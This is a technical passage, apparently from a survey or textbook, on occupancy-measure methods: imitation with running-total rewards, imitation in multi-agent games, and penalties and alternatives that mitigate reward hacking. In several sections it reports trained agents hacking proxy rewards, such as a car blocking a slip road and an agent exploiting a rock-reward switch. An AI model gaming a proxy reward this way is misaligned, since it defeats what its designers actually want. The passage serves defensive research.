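A policy that takes the step number as an input can reproduce the coin flip exactly, but in some other problems the state and the step number are not enough. Lazzati and Metelli prove that in one three-step problem, every policy that uses only these two inputs is at least 0.5 away from the expert.

A small game shows how this can happen. At the first step, the agent moves with equal probability to one of two states, which give rewards of 1 and 0 at the second step. Both lead to the same final state, where the agent can take another reward of 1 or leave it. The expert takes it only if the earlier reward was 0, so its total is always 1. Some taxi drivers work this way, going home once they have earned their target for the day. A learner that can't remember the earlier reward takes the final one with some fixed probability q. Whatever q is, half its runs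 end with a total of 0 or 2, each 1 away from the expert's total, so the distance is 0.5. With q = 1/2, the learner still matches the expert's occupancy measure exactly.

The learner only needs to remember the total reward so far. Lazzati and Metelli prove that for any expert, some policy that depends only on the state, the step and this running total has exactly the same distribution of returns. For each combination of these three, the policy takes each action as often as the expert does on average. Its action probabilities come from the same division that converts occupancies into a policy, with the running total added to the state. Because the number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the length of the run, they round each reward to a multiple of a number θ. Over H steps, this adds an error of at most Hθ.

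This idea leads to two algorithms, RS-BC and RS-KT. RS-BC is behaviour cloning with the rounded total added to the state, and it doesn't need the transition probabilities. RS-KT, which does need them, estimates the expert's distribution of returns from the demonstrations, then solves a linear program to find the policy whose distribution is closest. RS-BC's guarantee requires a number of demonstrations that grows with the number of states and actions, and with H⁶/ε³. For RS-KT's guarantee, the number grows only with H²/ε², because the algorithm only has to estimate the distribution of a single number, the return.

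Lazzati and Metelli compared these with ordinary cloning and MIMIC-MD on 50 random MDPs with two states, two actions and five steps. The experts' choices depended on their history, and θ was 0.05. The table gives the average distance between each method's distribution of returns and the expert's.

| Method | 20 demonstrations | 300 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RS-BC | 0.081 | 0.022 | 0.005 |
| RS-KT | 0.095 | 0.030 | 0.011 |
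| Behaviour cloning | 0.099 | 0.072 | 0.068 |
| MIMIC-MD | 0.127 | 0.074 | 0.068 |

The two older methods stop improving at an error of about 0.07 because no policy of the kind they search can match these experts. When the expert's actions depended only on the state and step, ordinary cloning was the best of the four methods. With coarse rounding (θ = 0.5), RS-KT's error stayed above 0.10 even with 10,000 demonstrations, which is worse than ordinary cloning.

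In MDPs with 300 states, RS-BC barely improved with more data and still had an error of 0.166 after 10,000 demonstrations. RS-KT's estimate of the expert's distribution was off by only 0.008. Lazzati and Metelli did not run the rest of RS-KT at this size because the linear program was too slow, but they argue that RS-KT's final error would be at most twice the estimate's error.

All these tests used small artificial problems and a known reward. If the reward is unknown, a moderate number of demonstrations is still enough to estimate the expert's distribution of returns under every possible reward at once, but Lazzati and Metelli don't have an efficient way to find a policy that matches them all.

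### When other agents can respond

A learner that matches the expert's occupancies never visits states the expert never visits, so its policy in those states can be anything. When several agents act at once, another agent's actions may lead the learner into one of those states.

*Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) studies this problem in Markov games, where each player has its own reward and the next state depends on everyone's actions. The experts play a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. The Nash gap of the learned policies is the most that any single player could gain by such a change, so a large gap means the learners are exploitable.

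For example, suppose two players have a deal that gives each a reward of 1/2 per step. At the first step, player 1 can break the deal and receive nothing for that step. Player 2 then either punishes, so that player 1 receives 0 forever, or gives in, so that player 1 receives 1 per step. The expert player 2 would punish, so the expert player 1 keeps the deal, and the demonstrations never include a broken deal. A learner in player 2's place can therefore match every occupancy and still give in. With γ = 0.9, player 1 then gets 5 by keeping the deal and 9 by breaking it, so the Nash gap is 4 despite the perfect match.

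Bergerault and colleagues adapt an earlier proof to show that the gap can grow in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), as fast as the total reward. They also prove that the problem disappears if the experts visit every state and the learners match the experts' visits to every state-action pair, because the learned policies are then identical to the experts'. In the example, it would be enough for some demonstrations to start just after player 1 has broken the deal.

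Matching only how often the experts visit each state is not enough, even if they visit every state. In one of Bergerault and colleagues' games, different combinations of actions can move two cooperating players through three states in the same way. The experts earn an average of 2/3 per step, while learners with the same state visits earn −1.

When the match is only approximate, we also need to know how sensitive each player's best policy is to the others' mistakes. The simplest case is a dominant strategy, which is best whatever the other players do. If every expert has one, Bergerault and colleagues prove that the Nash gap is at most

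2nε/(1 − γ)²

where n is the number of players and ε is the cloning error. To get ε, we add up the absolute differences between a learner's and its expert's action probabilities in each state, average over the experts' visits, and take the worst player. For two players with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 4, compared with a largest possible gap of 20 when rewards lie between −1 and 1. With γ = 0.99, the same error gives a bound of 400, which is useless because no gap can exceed 200.

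Keeping the deal in the example is not a dominant strategy, because breaking it is better against a player who gives in. For such games, Bergerault and colleagues replace 2nε with 2nε + δ(ε), where δ(ε) limits how far any player's best response can move when the others' policies change by ε. If a tiny change can reverse the best response, the bound is uninformative. They suggest that rewarding some randomness in the players' actions would make best responses change more smoothly.

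### Staying close to a trusted policy

So far, a small distance between occupancies has been a sign that the learner is doing well. It can also be a safeguard for a designer who has a flawed reward, called a proxy, and a policy that is safe but mediocre. In one traffic simulator, the designer wants short journeys but rewards the average speed of all cars. A trained car learns to stop on the slip road, which keeps highway traffic fast but prevents the cars behind it from joining. This is another case of reward hacking.

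A common defence against reward hacking is to penalise a policy for moving away from a trusted one. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization*, argue that this penalty should compare occupancies rather than action probabilities. In their example, a trusted driver goes slowly along a cliff, and the proxy rewards speed. A slightly higher probability of a sharp turn hardly changes the action probabilities, but it sends the car over the edge. The occupancies then change a great deal, because the wrecked car spends the rest of the run at the bottom. A penalty on action probabilities strong enough to prevent the crash would also prevent nearly any improvement.

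For rewards between 0 and 1, the loss in true reward is at most the sum of |x(s, a) − x_ref(s, a)| over all states and actions, where x_ref is the trusted policy's occupancy measure. This follows from the earlier argument about missing features if the whole reward is treated as unknown. A similar bound based on differences in action probabilities has an extra factor of 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, the limit on those differences has to be 100 times stricter to give the same guarantee.

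Laidlaw and colleagues' method, ORPO (occupancy-regularized policy optimization), trains a discriminator to distinguish the learner's visits from the trusted policy's, much as GAIL does. ORPO then subtracts the discriminator's score, weighted by λ, from the proxy reward. The designer can't use the true reward to choose λ, so Laidlaw and colleagues suggest the value at which the distance from the trusted policy drops most sharply. The table gives the median true reward over five runs with λ chosen this way. The tasks are watering tomatoes on a grid, merging traffic, giving insulin to a simulated patient and setting lockdown rules in a simulated pandemic.

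| Policy | Tomatoes | Traffic (thousands) | Insulin (thousands) | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | 5.86 | −2.28 | −72.6 | −12.3 |
| Proxy, no penalty | 2.35 | −57.4 | −599 | −29.6 |
| Proxy, penalty on actions | 4.59 | −55.1 | −460 | −23.1 |
| Proxy, penalty on occupancies | 6.84 | −1.25 | −182 | −11.9 |
| Trained on the true reward | 8.54 | −0.93 | −43.4 | −2.65 |

The occupancy penalty did much better than the action penalty on every task, and it beat the trusted policy on three of them. On the insulin task, the occupancy penalty did far worse than the trusted policy, so the rule for choosing λ is not safe to rely on. With the best λ, which a designer could find only by knowing the true reward, the occupancy penalty scored −48.9 on insulin and the action penalty scored −73.4. On traffic, the occupancy penalty's best result (−1.25) was close to the action penalty's (−1.33).

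Laidlaw and colleagues also tested how well each distance identified reward hacking during training. They measured the probability that a stretch of training with hacking had a larger distance than one without it. This probability was 0.94 to 1.00 for the occupancy distance and 0.79 to 0.98 for the action distance.

The paper shows that, for language models, the two penalties are equivalent under the usual training set-up, because the per-token differences add up to the difference between whole responses.

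### Preparing for the worst true reward

The right penalty size depends on how far we trust the proxy. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2025) gives a later version of the method that starts from the correlation r between the proxy and the true reward over the trusted policy's visits. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) also starts from this correlation, but optimizes for the worst true reward that has it.

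To see what the correlation guarantees, we rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the trusted policy's visits. We can then write

true reward = r × proxy + √(1 − r²) × Z

where Z also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and is uncorrelated with the proxy. Z acts as a missing feature whose size we know only on average, and only where the trusted policy goes. Let P be the new policy's average proxy reward per discounted step. Let χ² be the sum of (x − x_ref)²/x_ref over all state-action pairs, with occupancies rescaled to add up to 1. If the new policy visits only pairs that the trusted policy also visits, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

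gain in true reward ≥ rP − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²)

Suppose r = 0.6 and P = 1. If χ² is 1.25, the new policy gains at least 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2. If χ² is 2, the guarantee falls to 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so the policy may be worse than the trusted one. Dividing by x_ref heavily penalises going where the trusted policy rarely goes, because the correlation gives the least information about the true reward there.

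Laidlaw and colleagues' later penalty is proportional to √χ². Liu and colleagues subtract P² first, because a policy must change its visits somewhat to earn more proxy reward, and that part of the change doesn't depend on Z. A second version of their method assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with non-negative weights, as in Syed and Schapire's game.

Liu and colleagues compared their methods with ORPO on the same four tasks and on a language model. Their methods had better worst-case results and remained competitive on the true reward. The second result is more surprising, because the methods are trained for the worst case. When the evaluation included features absent during training, the version that assumed known features got worse, while the general version changed very little.

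Part of ORPO's weakness came from its discriminator, which had too few training updates to recognise all the unfamiliar states. With more updates, ORPO visited state-action pairs that the trusted policy never reached far less often. The theoretical guarantee doesn't cover those pairs, since the true reward there could be arbitrarily bad. Liu and colleagues excluded runs that entered them from the worst-case scores and reported the visits separately. They also say there is no principled way to choose r, which they set by trying several values.

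### When no penalty weight works

A penalty can prevent hacking and still rule out the policy we want. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested this directly on four small gridworlds. In each one, they trained a safe policy, a hacking policy that maximised the proxy, and a better policy that maximised the true reward. They then asked whether any λ would make

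proxy return − λ × (occupancy distance from the safe policy)

higher for the better policy than for the other two.

Suppose the proxy returns are 5 for the safe policy, 7 for the better one and 20 for the hacking one, and their distances from the safe policy are 0, 1 and 3. The better policy beats the safe one only if λ is below 2. It beats the hacking one only if 2λ is more than 13, so λ must be above 6.5. No λ satisfies both conditions. If the hacking policy were 9 away, any λ between about 1.6 and 2 would work. When the hacking policy is further away than the better one, a suitable λ exists exactly when the better policy gains more proxy return over the safe policy per unit of distance than the hacking policy does.

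The table gives the share of ten training runs in which some λ worked. Opryshko and colleagues tried two distances and two ways of adding randomness to the trained policies. "Soft" policies choose better-looking actions more often, and "mostly greedy" ones act at random 5% of the time and otherwise take the best-looking action.

| Policies and distance | Box moving | Absent supervisor | Tomato watering | Rocks and diamonds |
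|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Soft, KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Mostly greedy, √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| Mostly greedy, KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In rocks and diamonds, a switch sets the proxy reward to 10 for each rock, although the true reward is higher for diamonds. No λ worked in any run of this game. Even in the other games, a λ that worked in one run did not necessarily work in the next.

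The test is stricter than it may seem because it compares only three fixed policies. Training with a penalty could find a compromise that is safer than the hacking policy and better than the safe one. This fits Laidlaw and colleagues' results on their own tomato task, where the policy trained with the occupancy penalty did better than the trusted policy but not better than the one trained on the true reward. A penalty can therefore be useful even if it keeps the learner from reaching the best policy.

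Opryshko and colleagues' alternative does not use a trusted policy. Before learning from a surprising new experience, the agent predicts how it would behave if it learned from that experience and if it didn't, then scores both behaviours using its current estimate of the reward. It discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score. The method did about as well as training on the true reward in all four gridworlds and on three simulated robots. It requires some initial data without any reward hacking, and it can't help if the agent's reward estimate already favours the wrong behaviour.

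Another option is to add the missing part of the reward. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, ask a person to compare runs of the policy that maximises the proxy with runs of a reference policy, which doesn't have to perform well. A neural network learns a correction to the proxy from the answers. Where the proxy ranked two runs wrongly, training favours lowering the worse run's reward over raising the better run's, since most hacking comes from rewards that are too high. On benchmarks that included the traffic and pandemic problems, this method matched or beat learning a whole reward from comparisons, and it needed substantially fewer comparisons. The answers in these experiments came from a simulated person who knew the true reward.
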